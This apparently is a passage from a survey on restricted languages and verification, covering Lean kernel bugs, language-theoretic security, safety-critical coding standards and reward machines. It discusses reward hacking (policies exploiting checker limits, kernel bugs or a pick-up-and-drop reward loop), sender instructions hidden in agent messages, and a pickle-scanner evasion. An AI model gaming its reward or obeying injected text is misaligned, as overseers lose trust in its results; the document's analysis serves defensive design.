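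A small kernel can still have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traces this to a missing check in the kernel's code, not a flaw in Lean's logic. A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. Lawrence Paulson, who develops a rival system, responded in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that designs like Lean's put too much into the kernel. He also knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. That is decent evidence for running a second checker,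 although these bugs were found by a deliberate search, not through errors in submitted proofs.

Lean's developers have since added con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. Breitner, who created it with AI help, says some people feared that AI agents would exploit kernel bugs instead of proving theorems. He had not yet seen an agent do this without being asked.

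### When checking does not finish

A correct proof can still be too large for a checker to handle. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, warns that complicated proofs can make type checkers use huge amounts of memory. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says his computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 GB. One Lean project now exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says the current way of running external checkers does not scale to that size.

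On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is 17 million lines long. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, because a valid proof of a misstated theorem would not establish the hypothesis. Lean's own kernel, con-leche and several other checkers then accepted the exported proof. Because the export is plain data, malicious code in the original files could not interfere with these checks.

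*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the results of checking the exported proof, which takes up about 62 GB. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took a little over three minutes on 64. A third checker, lean4lean, checked the proof's 175,187 modules one at a time and stopped on five because they reached its default step limit. All five passed when Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche returned no verdict because it didn't support one of the data types in the proof.

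A training run that counted every result other than "accepted" as a failure would have given these checks of a correct proof a reward of 0. Policies trained that way would learn to write proofs that a particular checker can check within a particular limit. That objective may be reasonable, but it differs from proving the theorem.

The Riemann hypothesis can also be stated in a total language like Lean, even though it concerns infinitely many complex numbers and no checker could test it by trying them all. It can serve as an objective because the policy has to supply a proof, and a terminating program can check each step. The warehouse robot can supply only a record of events, and a proof about that record would still depend on whether the sensors had reported `wet` and `dock` correctly.

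## Language-theoretic security and the limits of its argument

Total languages restrict the program that computes a result. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, starts with the data that the program reads, because an attacker can often choose that data. Similarly, a reward evaluator reads data that the policy produced, whether or not the policy behaves like an attacker.

### Recognizers and weird machines

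Sassaman and colleagues treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language. The code that handles input is then a recognizer, which must decide whether each input belongs to that language and reject it if it doesn't. In most software, no single piece of code does this. Programmers add checks by hand wherever they think of them, so some invalid inputs get through, and the code behind the checks runs on data its author assumed it would never receive.

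*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes what attackers can do with such code. One example is `printf`, a C function that prints text according to a format string. A `%n` in the format string makes `printf` store the number of characters printed so far at an address in memory. If a program lets an attacker supply the format string, the attacker can write a chosen number into memory by controlling how much text `printf` prints.

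That amounts to one instruction, and an attacker who finds several can chain them into a program that runs entirely on the target's own code. The unintended computer that runs this program is called a weird machine. An exploit is a program for a weird machine. Bratus and colleagues also regard an exploit as a proof that the machine exists, since it makes the target do something its designers thought impossible.

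Proponents of language-theoretic security recall the Good Times hoax, an early warning that just reading a certain email would cause havoc. Experts laughed because plain text couldn't do that. A few years later, email programs began to accept HTML messages with executable content, which gave every sender more computing power on the recipient's machine, and "don't open strange emails" became reasonable advice.

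### Minimal power and equivalent parsing

One of the two design principles that Sassaman and colleagues draw from this is minimal computational power, which treats power as a privilege and applies to the parser as well as the input format. If a format doesn't need lists inside lists, its designer should leave them out, and a finite-state machine may then be enough to read it. They also imagine hardware that reconfigures itself as a finite-state machine or a pushdown automaton for each parsing task, so that an attacker who took over the parser would have no more computational power than the task required.

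*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, a technical report by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), cites the W3C's rule of least power as similar to its own principle. But Berners-Lee wanted weak languages so that readers could do more with a text, while LangSec researchers want them to limit what a sender can do to the reader. The report adds that for the most powerful languages, a recognizer is certain to stop only on valid inputs, so an invalid one can make it run forever.

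The principle of equivalent parsing is that when components of a system receive the same message, they should parse it the same way, because security often depends on it. A parser differential is an input that they parse differently. Sassaman and colleagues recommend keeping messages within deterministic context-free languages, such as JSON, so that an algorithm can still check whether two grammars are equivalent.

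### One certificate name, three readings

The best-known parser differentials involve X.509 certificates, which vouch for a website's identity. A certificate authority signs a certificate after checking that the applicant controls the named site. In 2009 Dan Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman examined how different programs handled unusual certificates. One contained this name, where CN stands for "common name" and the asterisk matches anything:

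```
CN=www.badguy.com/CN=www.bank.com/CN=www.bank2.com/CN=*
```

| Software | Sites it accepts the certificate for |
|---|---|
| OpenSSL | www.badguy.com |
| Internet Explorer | www.bank.com and www.bank2.com |
| Firefox | any site |

A certificate authority that checked the request with OpenSSL would see only a site that the applicant owned. Firefox would then accept the signed certificate from someone impersonating any bank.

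The example shows how dangerous parser differentials are, but it fits the theory of equivalence less well. Two grammars are equivalent if they accept the same strings, and all three programs accepted this string but interpreted it differently. Certificates do use a complicated notation, which according to Sassaman and colleagues needs a context-sensitive parser. But the difference arose in a flat list of names, because the programs had no shared rule about which name to use. Sassaman and colleagues also propose comparing the structures that two parsers build from the same input, which does reveal this sort of difference.

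The equivalence algorithm works on grammars, but most parsers are handwritten programs. Rice's theorem applies to those programs however simple the format is. Developers can avoid this problem by generating every parser from one written grammar. Even then, Momot, Bratus and colleagues concede in *The Seven Turrets of Babel* that running the equivalence check is "hardly practical" for software developers.

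### Seven kinds of input error

Momot and colleagues wanted to give code auditors something more useful than telling programmers to be careful. They sorted input-handling errors into seven classes:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing: validity checks scattered through the processing code | A web framework forgot to filter dots from file paths, so visitors could reach other directories |
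| Input-handling code with more power than it needs | A search engine accepted queries in a full programming language, and attackers ran their own code |
| An input language beyond deterministic context-free | An image format could move the drawing position, and Adobe Reader wrote pixels outside the image's memory |
| Components that interpret the input differently | Android's signature checker and its installer read different contents from one package |
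| An incomplete specification | An old encryption protocol didn't say when part of a key could travel unencrypted |
| A field with two meanings | A field that named a key could also mean "no authentication required" |
| Permissive processing of invalid input | OpenSSL answered requests that claimed to be longer than they were (the Heartbleed bug) |

Programmers sometimes defend permissive processing by citing Postel's principle of being liberal in what one accepts. Momot and colleagues argue instead that a program should validate the whole input before acting on any of it, with a parser whose code follows the written grammar. However, at LangSec in 2026, J Peter Brady and Sean Smith noted that comprehensive validation at every function boundary adds overhead that deters adoption, and presented a tool that finds unnecessary repeated checks.

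To test their classes, Momot and colleagues read the reports of 47 security flaws in OpenSSL from January 2015 to June 2016. They estimated that better input handling would have prevented 35 of them. Most of the other 12 involved cryptography or the timing of simultaneous operations. They attributed 13 flaws mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input.

People who favour the approach made these judgements in hindsight. Even so, they attributed none of the 47 flaws to an input language more complex than deterministic context-free, which counts against part of the approach. In this sample, separating validation from processing would have helped much more than moving to a simpler class of language in the Chomsky hierarchy.

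### From undecidable to insecure

Sassaman and colleagues hold that a system whose inputs are not simple to parse "cannot in practice be made secure", a stronger claim than that simple formats are safer. They reason that if no algorithm can separate valid inputs from invalid ones, the checks programmers write are unlikely to match their assumptions.

This doesn't follow from the theorems, because a program can refuse any input it can't decide about, just as Lean rejects some functions that would have terminated. The LangSec defence against SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, also relies on refusing input. Robert Hansen and Patterson proposed that each application define the small part of SQL it needs and refuse everything else, even though the database still understands the full, Turing-complete language. A defender of the strong claim could fairly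 reply that the application's input language is now simple, but then a powerful language can be made safe to use by limiting what one accepts from it.

The theft from The DAO in 2016 is another doubtful case. The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, and Momot and colleagues blame the theft on the Turing-completeness of Ethereum's language. But Ethereum charges for every operation, so every program stops once its budget runs out. Guaranteed termination did not prevent the theft, because the thief exploited a different mistake. The program paid out money before recording the withdrawal, so a recipient could call it again and collect more. A careful reader could have found this mistake without solving the halting problem.

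Parsers for simple formats also fail. Nginx, a widely used web server, reads some of its traffic with a hand-written finite-state machine, the weak kind of recognizer that LangSec recommends. This parser had an arithmetic error in how it handled the lengths of data chunks. According to Momot and colleagues, the error took over ten years to discover, although people had understood a very similar bug in the Apache server since 2002. They blame the code's layout, in which 57 `switch` statements with 272 single-character cases mixed all the parts of the grammar together.

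Some digital radios use an even simpler recognizer that looks for a fixed pattern marking the start of a transmission. If noise damages the real marker, the radio may treat a second marker, hidden by an attacker inside the message, as the start of a genuine transmission. Sassaman and colleagues describe this attack themselves and say that a correct parser cannot make a system unexploitable.

A format's formal class can also depend on details that have little to do with its safety. Sassaman and colleagues class formats with length fields as at least context-sensitive, which is correct if lengths are unbounded. But a two-byte length field followed by the number of bytes it specifies allows only finitely many messages, and every finite language is regular. The format of the requests behind Heartbleed is therefore regular, the weakest class in the Chomsky hierarchy.

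### The same inputs, with and without an exploit

Dullien's 2017 paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* replaces the informal idea of a weird machine with exact definitions. Dartmouth's page on the concept's history, *What are Weird Machines?*, singles it out among attempts at a formal description.

Dullien starts with the finite-state machine that the programmer intended, which may be enormous and which the real program emulates on a general-purpose computer. Normally the computer's memory either represents an intended state or is moving between two of them. Any other condition of memory is a weird state. A program in a weird state keeps applying its usual operations to data that no longer means what it should, and each new input triggers another operation. An exploit is a sequence of inputs that uses these operations to violate a security property.

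The paper's example is a server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of 32-bit numbers, with each pair made up of a password and a secret. Anyone who sends a stored password receives its secret, and the server deletes the pair. The server counts as secure if an attacker can do no better than guess passwords. Dullien wrote the server in two ways, one with a plain array and one with linked lists, in which each record holds the address of the next. The attacker may pause either program once and flip any single bit of memory outside the processor's registers.

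This is enough to defeat the linked lists:

1. The attacker stores and removes pairs until the attacker's own records sit just before the victim's.
2. The attacker flips a bit in one address, so that it points to the second number of a record instead of the first.
3. The server now reads the attacker's stored secret as a password, and the victim's password as the address of the next record.
4. The attacker sends that supposed password. The server deletes the misread record, and in doing so overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict.
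5. The attacker sends that number and receives the victim's secret.

The array version resists the same attacker. Dullien proves that whatever an attacker could learn by flipping a bit, an attacker without this ability could learn in at most 10,000 extra steps. The proof assumes that the array version is secure if nobody tampers with its memory.

Both servers accept the same inputs, pairs of fixed-size numbers, and neither has a parsing bug. The class of the input language therefore cannot determine on its own whether a program is exploitable. LangSec's advice still helps keep programs out of weird states, since programming mistakes are, in Dullien's view, probably their most common cause. But how much an attacker can do after reaching one depends on the rest of the program, in this example on how it stores its data.

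Dullien also objects to the habit of demonstrating an exploit by showing that a weird machine is Turing-complete, because an attacker needs only enough power to violate one security property. A case described by Momot and colleagues supports this. TrueType fonts contain a Turing-complete language, but a serious exploit that used it needed only the power of a machine with strictly limited memory.

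### Parser differentials in model files

Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, is a popular way to share machine-learning models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python executes in order, without branches. Some instructions can import and call Python functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, therefore scans pickle files for dangerous calls.

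Pickle has no official specification. Python comes with three separate parsers for it. Two load files, and the third, which scanners use, only lists a file's instructions. In *PickleFuzzer*, Applegate and Kellas (2026) worked out a grammar from the parsers' code, generated random files from it and compared how the three parsers handled each file. They found 14 discrepancies, each within ten minutes of running time. An experienced auditor working by hand took 60 hours to find 14, ten of which were the same.

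Four of the 14 could get a malicious file past a scanner. In one case the two loaders accepted numbers in hexadecimal, such as `0x1337`, while the scanners' parser accepted only decimal. Applegate and Kellas put such a number at the start of a file that ran a shell command. The scanner reported a parsing error and then listed no infected files. Python's developers had fixed three of the four by the time the paper appeared.

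This is good evidence for the principle of equivalent parsing, especially because the files that triggered discrepancies averaged only 2.4 instructions. It is weaker evidence that limiting a language's computing power makes it safe. Pickle has no loops, and its danger comes from the functions it has the authority to call. A scanner that treated every unreadable file as dangerous would also have stopped this attack, even if it parsed hexadecimal differently from the loaders.

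### Valid commands that do harm

In *LangSec revisited*, a friendly critique of LangSec, Poll (2018) points out that many attacks need no parsing bug. In SQL injection, a web application pastes a visitor's text into a query, which the database parses and executes correctly. The attacker uses an intended feature that was accidentally exposed. Poll says that Momot and colleagues' classes leave out many of the mistakes behind such attacks, and the remedies for them.

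Stricter validation may not prevent SQL injection. O'Brien is a valid surname, yet its apostrophe can end a piece of quoted text in SQL and turn whatever follows into commands. In the lecture notes *Secure Input Handling*, Poll (2024) warns that validating inputs can be "a totally wrong way" to tackle some problems. The standard remedy for SQL injection is to set the query's structure in advance, so that the visitor's text can only supply values. This reduces the power of what the application sends to the database, as LangSec recommends. Poll lists it alongside other remedies, such as type systems that track which data came from untrusted sources.

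Language models have created a new version of the problem. Von Hippel and Miyazono (*Research Report*, 2025) consider software that acts on a model's text, either as structured output, such as JSON with required fields, or as a tool call, which names a function for the software to run. If a database tool runs whatever SQL the model writes, an attacker who can influence the model's prompt can also influence the database. Von Hippel and Miyazono would have the tool accept only a safe, predefined subset of SQL.

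Their evidence about industry practice is thin. One company that hosts and routes models for customers told them that 21.2% of requests involved structured outputs and 32.7% involved tool calls. Their survey covered five founders of startups backed by a single investor, and they call the results anecdotal. Their argument about security doesn't depend on these numbers, but parsing can't enforce all the policies they want, such as a limit of 100 weather queries per second. Each query could be valid on its own, so a parser that checks messages one at a time can't detect that there are too many.

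### A provably simple language for agents

*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) follows LangSec's principles more closely than most existing protocols for software agents. It has eight basic kinds of message, such as `tell` and `ask`, and agents can teach one another new kinds by sending definitions in the same format. Three rules restrict these definitions. A definition cannot refer to itself, directly or through other definitions. It must declare limits on the resources it uses, such as at most 64 levels of nesting. It also cannot redefine the eight basic kinds of message.

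O'Connor proved in Lean that the language remains deterministic context-free however many extensions an agent installs. The proofs, which contain 176 theorems, also show that the parser accepts exactly the messages the grammar allows. A simple message takes less than 400 nanoseconds to process, so speed is not an obstacle. The proofs apply to a model in Lean, from which O'Connor extracted a working parser. O'Connor tested the separate Rust library, intended for practical use, against that parser but did not prove the library correct.

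The guarantee ends where the message's meaning begins. This is a valid CBCL message:

```
(tell @bob "The meeting is at 3pm")
```

The parser can identify exactly where the English text starts and stops. But if Bob is a language model, it will read that text, and the grammar allows the sender to put instructions there instead of a meeting time. O'Connor argues correctly that a CBCL parser never confuses instructions with data, but the model behind the parser still might. O'Connor also says that the guarantees do not cover tools or agents' actions.

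CBCL's extensions cannot add up the items on an invoice, compute a checksum over other fields or check that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation. O'Connor leaves such work to ordinary application code. Many rewards depend on this kind of calculation. If the warehouse robot reported its events in CBCL, the parser could guarantee that every report was well formed, but other code would still have to keep track of the earlier reports and determine whether the package had reached the dock.

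## Restricted languages in safety-critical control software

Control software in aircraft, trains and chemical plants mainly keeps track of events and decides how to respond. Its engineers have restricted their programming languages for decades, and can often name the analysis that each restriction makes possible. A flight controller has to finish each calculation within milliseconds, so its engineers need a bound on running time, which is stronger than Turner's guarantee of termination.

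### Ten rules for spacecraft code

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) writes much of its critical software in C, a language with few built-in protections. Gerard Holzmann, who managed its Laboratory for Reliable Software, thought that most coding standards had too many rules and that tools could check too few of them. Holzmann, in *The Power of Ten*, proposed just ten. Six of them restrict or add to the code in ways that directly help analysis or testing:

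| Rule | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| No `goto` and no recursion, direct or indirect | No chain of function calls can return to its start, so a tool can follow every chain to its end |
| Every loop has a fixed limit that a tool can prove | The tool can show that the code will not run away |
| No memory allocation after start-up | A tool can prove that the program fits in its memory |
| At least two assertions per function on average | The program detects conditions that should never occur, and can recover |
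| Little use of the preprocessor, which edits code before compilation | There are fewer versions to test (ten on/off options can produce 1,024) |
| At most one level of pointer dereferencing, and no function pointers | A tool can follow the data and see which function each call reaches |

The other four rules limit functions to about 60 lines, keep variables as local as possible, require each function to check its parameters and the return values of functions it calls, and require all code to pass daily automatic analysis without warnings.

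The proof about memory depends on banning allocation after start-up, recursion and function pointers. Without allocation after start-up, only the stack, which holds the data of functions still running, can grow. Recursion could make it grow without limit, and a function pointer, a variable that determines which function to call, could hide recursion from the tool. With all three banned, the tool can find the chain of calls that needs the most memory and compare that amount with the memory the spacecraft has.

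Holzmann counts a loop as a violation if the checking tool can't prove a limit on its number of iterations, even if the loop would stop. A programmer looping through a list of unknown length has to add an explicit maximum and return an error when the loop exceeds it. For code that is supposed to run forever, such as a scheduler, the tool must instead prove that it cannot stop. Turner makes much the same distinction with separate rules for finite and endless data.

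NASA describes a positive reaction to the rules at JPL. Holzmann called the early results encouraging, but gave no defect figures.

### MISRA C and rules that no tool can fully check

JPL's coding standard for flight software cites both Holzmann's rules and MISRA C, the best-known restricted version of C. MISRA C began in the car industry, where Ford and Land Rover were each writing their own rules, and a British consortium published the first edition in 1998. *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018) reports that the main safety standards for cars, railways, aircraft and medical devices now require or recommend language restrictions of this kind.

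One reason to restrict C in safety-critical software is that its standard leaves the result of many operations undefined. Shifting a 32-bit number left by 32 places should push out every digit and leave 0. But most Intel processors use only the last five binary digits of the shift count, which are all zeros for 32, so the number doesn't change. C allows either result, or any other. The MISRA C guidelines ban such operations, along with features that programmers easily misuse. Each guideline is mandatory, required or advisory, and a project may break a required one if it records a formal justification.

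A simply worded rule can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can check it correctly for every program. In *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*, Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2022) count 37 undecidable rules among the 158 in an amended version of MISRA C:2012. One is the ban on recursion, because MISRA C allows function pointers and because a recursive call in code that never runs doesn't count as a violation. When a tool can't decide whether a program breaks a rule, it has to report "don't know", raise a possible false alarm or risk missing a violation.

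Bagnara and colleagues would often prefer a stricter rule if a tool can decide whether code complies with it. Banning function pointers, as Holzmann does, makes recursion easy to detect. Requiring every local variable declaration to supply an initial value prevents a program from reading the variable before setting it. Recent versions of two major compilers can add these values automatically, with at most a negligible slowdown. Such rules forbid some harmless programs, but they let a developer know that the code complies.

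Other rules are harder to repair. MISRA C forbids operations whose removal would not change the program's behaviour. An ordinary loop that sends a byte one bit at a time can break this rule, because it may shift a marker after each bit and the last shift has no effect. Proving that a program complies would require showing that no combination of its operations could be removed without changing its behaviour. Another rule forbids opening the same file for reading and writing at the same time through separate streams. Whether two names refer to the same file depends on the file system, so compliance cannot always be determined from the code alone.

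The current edition is MISRA C:2025. Perforce's *What Developers Need to Know About MISRA C:2025* (2025) calls it a less substantial update than the 2023 edition. eeNews Europe reports that the 2023 edition added rules for multithreading and merged earlier versions into one document.

### SPARK and synchronous languages

SPARK goes further than the C standards, because its tools can prove that a program does what its author specified. It is a subset of Ada, a language designed for military and other critical systems. Its original version excluded pointers, recursion and functions with side effects. SPARK also forbids harmful aliasing, where a program changes a piece of memory under one name while relying on it under another. Assigning a value to one variable therefore doesn't change any other, so a tool can check each procedure separately.

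The author adds contracts that state what must be true before and after a procedure runs:

```ada
procedure Record_Delivery (Count : in out Natural)
  with Pre  => Count < Natural'Last,
       Post => Count = Count'Old + 1;
```

Any code that calls this procedure must guarantee that the count is below the largest number the type can hold. The tool then tries to prove that the procedure always adds exactly one and cannot overflow. Later versions of SPARK allow recursion, and pointers if only one at a time can be used to change the data. The designers relaxed these restrictions once their tools could handle the features.

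Lustre, which French researchers developed in the 1980s, is built around the cycle of a controller. In every cycle the controller reads its sensors, calculates its outputs and stores what it needs for the next cycle. Suppose the warehouse robot has a brake that must come on when a wheel touches wet floor and stay on until an operator resets it:

```lustre
node Brake (wet, reset : bool) returns (brake : bool);
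let
  brake = wet or (false -> (pre brake and not reset));
tel
```

`pre brake` is the value of `brake` in the previous cycle, and `false ->` supplies a value for the first cycle, which has no predecessor. The compiler rejects any definition in which a value depends on itself within one cycle. Each `pre` needs a fixed amount of storage, here one bit. The compiled program has no recursion or open-ended loops, so engineers can calculate the longest time a cycle could take on their processor and check that it is short enough. A tool can also check every case for this brake, because `wet`, `reset` and the stored bit have only eight combinations.

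SCADE, a commercial tool based on the language Lustre, lets engineers draw Lustre's equations as diagrams and generates C code from them. Airbus uses it for flight-control software.

### Fixed, limited and full variability

The standards for industrial plants tie the amount of required evidence to the kind of language. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its adaptation for process industries such as chemicals and oil. They distinguish three kinds:

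| Kind of language | What the user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Set a few parameters | The pressure at which an alarm sounds |
| Limited variability | Combine predefined functions | Ladder diagram, function block diagram |
| Full variability | Write any program | C, C++, Java, Pascal |

A ladder diagram looks like an electrical circuit. The brake above would be a relay that switches on when the floor is wet and keeps itself on until someone presses reset.

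IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the consolidated text of the main part of IEC 61511, applies to application programs written in fixed and limited-variability languages. It refers anyone who uses a full-variability language, or who develops the software built into a device, to the software part of IEC 61508. Kenexis says in a podcast that the choice of language determines whether a project must follow the "hundred-plus pages of rules" in IEC 61508.

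exida's *Limited variability language (LVL)* defines limited variability by a language's ready-made, application-specific functions and by how closely a program corresponds to the job it has to do, rather than by computing power. A block in the diagram may contain C code of any complexity, which its manufacturer has to justify under IEC 61508. Under the standards, the difficult programming is therefore left to a specialist who can verify a block once for many plants. The labelling function in a reward machine also hides ordinary code, but often there is no such specialist to write and verify it.

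The current version of IEC 61511 is still the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), released in February, collects all the parts of that version. The software part of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on its replacement, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and publication is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The new edition clarifies the requirements for formal methods and updates its guidance on limited-variability programming to match IEC's *Programmable controllers* (2025), which defines the usual languages for industrial controllers.

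### Do the restrictions reduce faults?

SPARK has a good record, although it is hard to say how much of that is due to the language. The best-known public example is Tokeneer, which the US National Security Agency commissioned as an experiment. It is a system for controlling entry to a secure room, written in about 10,000 lines of SPARK. People who examined it after its release in 2008 found only a handful of errors. But its developers were experts who wrote a mathematical specification before programming, and nobody built the same system in C with equal care.

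The evidence on MISRA C is less favorable. In *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008), Boogerd and Moonen studied the driver for a device that let phones receive television. Its developers at the chip company NXP had not followed a coding standard, so the code broke 72 of the 141 rules in the 2004 edition. Boogerd and Moonen traced the violations through 214 versions to see whether they were on lines that developers later changed to fix a fault.

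About 17% of all lines were involved in a fix, so violations of a useful rule should fall on such lines more often than that. Nine of the 72 rules met this standard by the study's test, and 29 never pointed to a fault. Nine may be an overcount, because four of those rules had only two violations each, one of which was on a line involved in a fix. Two lines chosen at random would include at least one such line 31% of the time.

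Rewriting code to satisfy a useless rule can also introduce faults. An older study by Adams put the chance that a correction introduces a new fault at 15%. Boogerd and Moonen calculate that at this rate, 61 of the 72 rules would not have been worth enforcing, and that full compliance might have made the software less reliable. This is a good argument against rewriting old code wholesale, but a weaker one against applying the rules to new code, which programmers can write to the standard from the start.

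In *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (2009), Boogerd and Moonen repeated the study on a larger television component from the same company. Ten of 88 rules helped to locate faults, but only one of those was among the nine from the first project. One rule accounted for 83% of all violations. Three of the ten useful rules concerned conversions between number types, which an architect on the project had already suspected of causing faults. These results support choosing rules for a particular project over enforcing a whole standard.

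These studies test only whether violations mark existing faults, but a rule could be worthwhile for other reasons. For example, a ban on recursion lets a tool prove that a program will not run out of stack memory, even if no recursive function in the project has ever failed. Holzmann's rules are easier to defend this way than the more miscellaneous rules of MISRA C, because he explains how most of them help with analysis or testing.

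### Two differences between a controller and a reward function

Engineers check a safety controller against a requirement written separately from its code. Under IEC 61511, they first analyse the hazards of the plant, then write down what the safety system must do, and only then program it. If the code released a robot's brake on a wet floor and the requirement said to keep it applied, a reviewer could see the contradiction. The requirement may itself be wrong, but the code and the requirement at least have to agree.

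A reward function is often the only exact statement of what its author wants, so it serves as its own specification. A SPARK tool could prove that the warehouse reward never overflows and returns 1 only after `pickup` and then `dock`. The robot that drops its package on the way still satisfies that contract. A separate requirement, such as the package being at the dock when the function returns 1, would expose the flaw.

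The second difference is that during training the optimizer searches for inputs that would make the objective fail, whereas nothing in a chemical plant searches for readings that would make its controller fail. Operators sometimes bypass a safety device that slows them down, and intruders may attack a plant, but outside the hazard analysis, the IEC 61508 series sets no requirements of its own for malicious action and refers readers to security standards.

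A good service record is weaker evidence for a reward function than for a controller. If one run in a million triggers a certain fault, it will probably never appear in 10,000 runs of a controller. Ten million training runs will trigger it about ten times by chance, and more often if the fault increases reward and the policy learns to cause it.

Proofs are more reliable because they cover every input, including those that an optimizer finds. If a tool has proved that a reward program stops within 1,000 steps, no output from a policy can make the program hang, provided that the policy cannot change the program. Holzmann's first three rules would therefore be useful in a reward evaluator that reads long or strange outputs from a policy. A laboratory could also grade evidence as IEC 61511 does, approving a string comparison after a brief look but demanding a separate written requirement and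 an independent review for any reward written in unrestricted Python.

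## Rewards written in restricted languages

The most direct way to apply the rule of least power to an optimizer is to write the objective in a weak language. An author or a tool can then find some mistakes by analysing the objective before training starts, which saves time and may prevent damage to a real robot.

### Reward machines and temporal logic

Toro Icarte and colleagues would call the warehouse table in the first section a simple reward machine, because each transition has a fixed numerical reward. In their full definition, a state can supply a reward function instead of a number, so a machine could reward speed during the search and smooth driving afterwards.

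Most reinforcement learning assumes a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest transition in the environment. The warehouse reward may not be Markov, because the robot is rewarded for reaching the dock only after a pick-up, and its camera may not show whether a pick-up has happened. Adding the reward machine's current state to the policy's input solves this problem.

The training algorithm can also use the machine. Normally it can only query the reward for its current situation, but Toro Icarte and colleagues give it the whole machine. If the robot drives to the dock with an empty gripper, it earns nothing, but an algorithm that has the machine can calculate what the same drive would have earned in the Carrying state and learn from that. So at least the training algorithm reads a reward machine's definition in every run, whereas an ordinary reward function may be used without anyone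 or anything reading its definition.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which engineers first used to verify systems, describes whole runs instead of single steps. Its main operators are `G` (always), `F` (eventually), `X` (at the next step) and `U` (until). An author might write the warehouse task like this:

```
F (pickup and F dock) and G (not wet)
```

This is slightly stricter than the table, because "always" still applies after the delivery, when the table has already reached Done. An exact match takes more care:

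```
(not wet) U (pickup and not wet and
             ((not wet) U (dock and not wet)))
```

The optimizer then maximises the probability that a run satisfies the formula. According to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), reward machines can express everything that LTL can for runs of finite length, so an author can write a formula and have a program translate it into a reward machine.

### A loop that pays

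Suppose the author worries that the robot will never find the package, and adds a reward of 1 for each pick-up. The machine now looks like this:

| From | Event | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | `pickup` | Carrying | 1 |
| Carrying | `drop` | Searching | 0 |
| Carrying | `dock` | Done | 10 |
| Searching or Carrying | `wet` | Failed | 0 |

Picking the package up and dropping it takes four steps. Delivery happens at the twentieth step and ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps counted from zero, a robot that repeats the pick-up forever earns

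0.99³ + 0.99⁷ + 0.99¹¹ + … = 0.99³ / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 24.6

while the payment for delivery is worth

10 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 8.3

The pick-up on the way to the dock adds just under 1, which brings delivery to about 9.2. A well-trained policy will therefore never deliver the package.

A tool can find this loop without any training. For each state, it calculates the largest total reward the machine can collect on the way there in at most one transition, then in at most two, and so on. This machine has four states, so any path of more than three transitions must revisit one of them. If allowing a fourth transition still raises some state's total, the machine contains a cycle with a positive total reward. The best total for Searching is 1 with three transitions and 2 with four, which reveals the cycle from Searching to Carrying and back. The work grows with the number of states multiplied by the number of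 transitions, so the tool can handle machines with thousands of states.

No procedure can determine whether an arbitrary Python reward function contains a loop that gives rewards endlessly. For any program, one can write a reward function that runs the program for one more step at each event and, once the program has stopped, gives a reward of 1 for every further event. This function has an endless reward loop if and only if the program stops, so a procedure that could detect such loops in every Python function would solve the halting problem. A reviewer could easily spot the loop in a Python version of the warehouse reward, and a tool could handle many similar functions, but the graph search works for every reward machine.

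The search can't show whether looping earns more than delivering, because the graph doesn't record how long each transition takes. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) calculates a value for each state of a machine by treating every transition as a single step. For this machine, its formula favours delivery if the discount per transition is 0.9 and looping if it is 0.99. Adding up the rewards around a cycle avoids having to choose a discount, but can miss a small net gain. If each drop gives a reward of −1, the rewards around the loop add up to zero, but looping is still worth about 0.5 when each drop comes two steps after the pick-up, because discounting shrinks the later penalty.

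A robot can collect the reward from a cycle in the graph only if it can complete that cycle in the environment. If the gripper can release a package only at the dock, the robot can never complete the loop. Some rewarded cycles are also intentional. Parac and colleagues tested a task that requires visiting a red, a green and a blue triangle repeatedly, so a person has to decide which cycles are mistakes. The search also can't detect that an event is missing from the table. It would find no rewarded cycle in the original warehouse table, even though that table rewarded a robot that had dropped its package.

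Once the author knows about the loop, the obvious repair is a larger reward for delivery. It would have to exceed about 28.6, and with a discount factor of 0.999 it would have to exceed about 253. Potential-based shaping, which Parac and colleagues use, is more reliable. The author gives each machine state a potential, say 1 for Carrying and 0 for the others, and adds to each step's reward

γ × (potential of the new state) − (potential of the old state)

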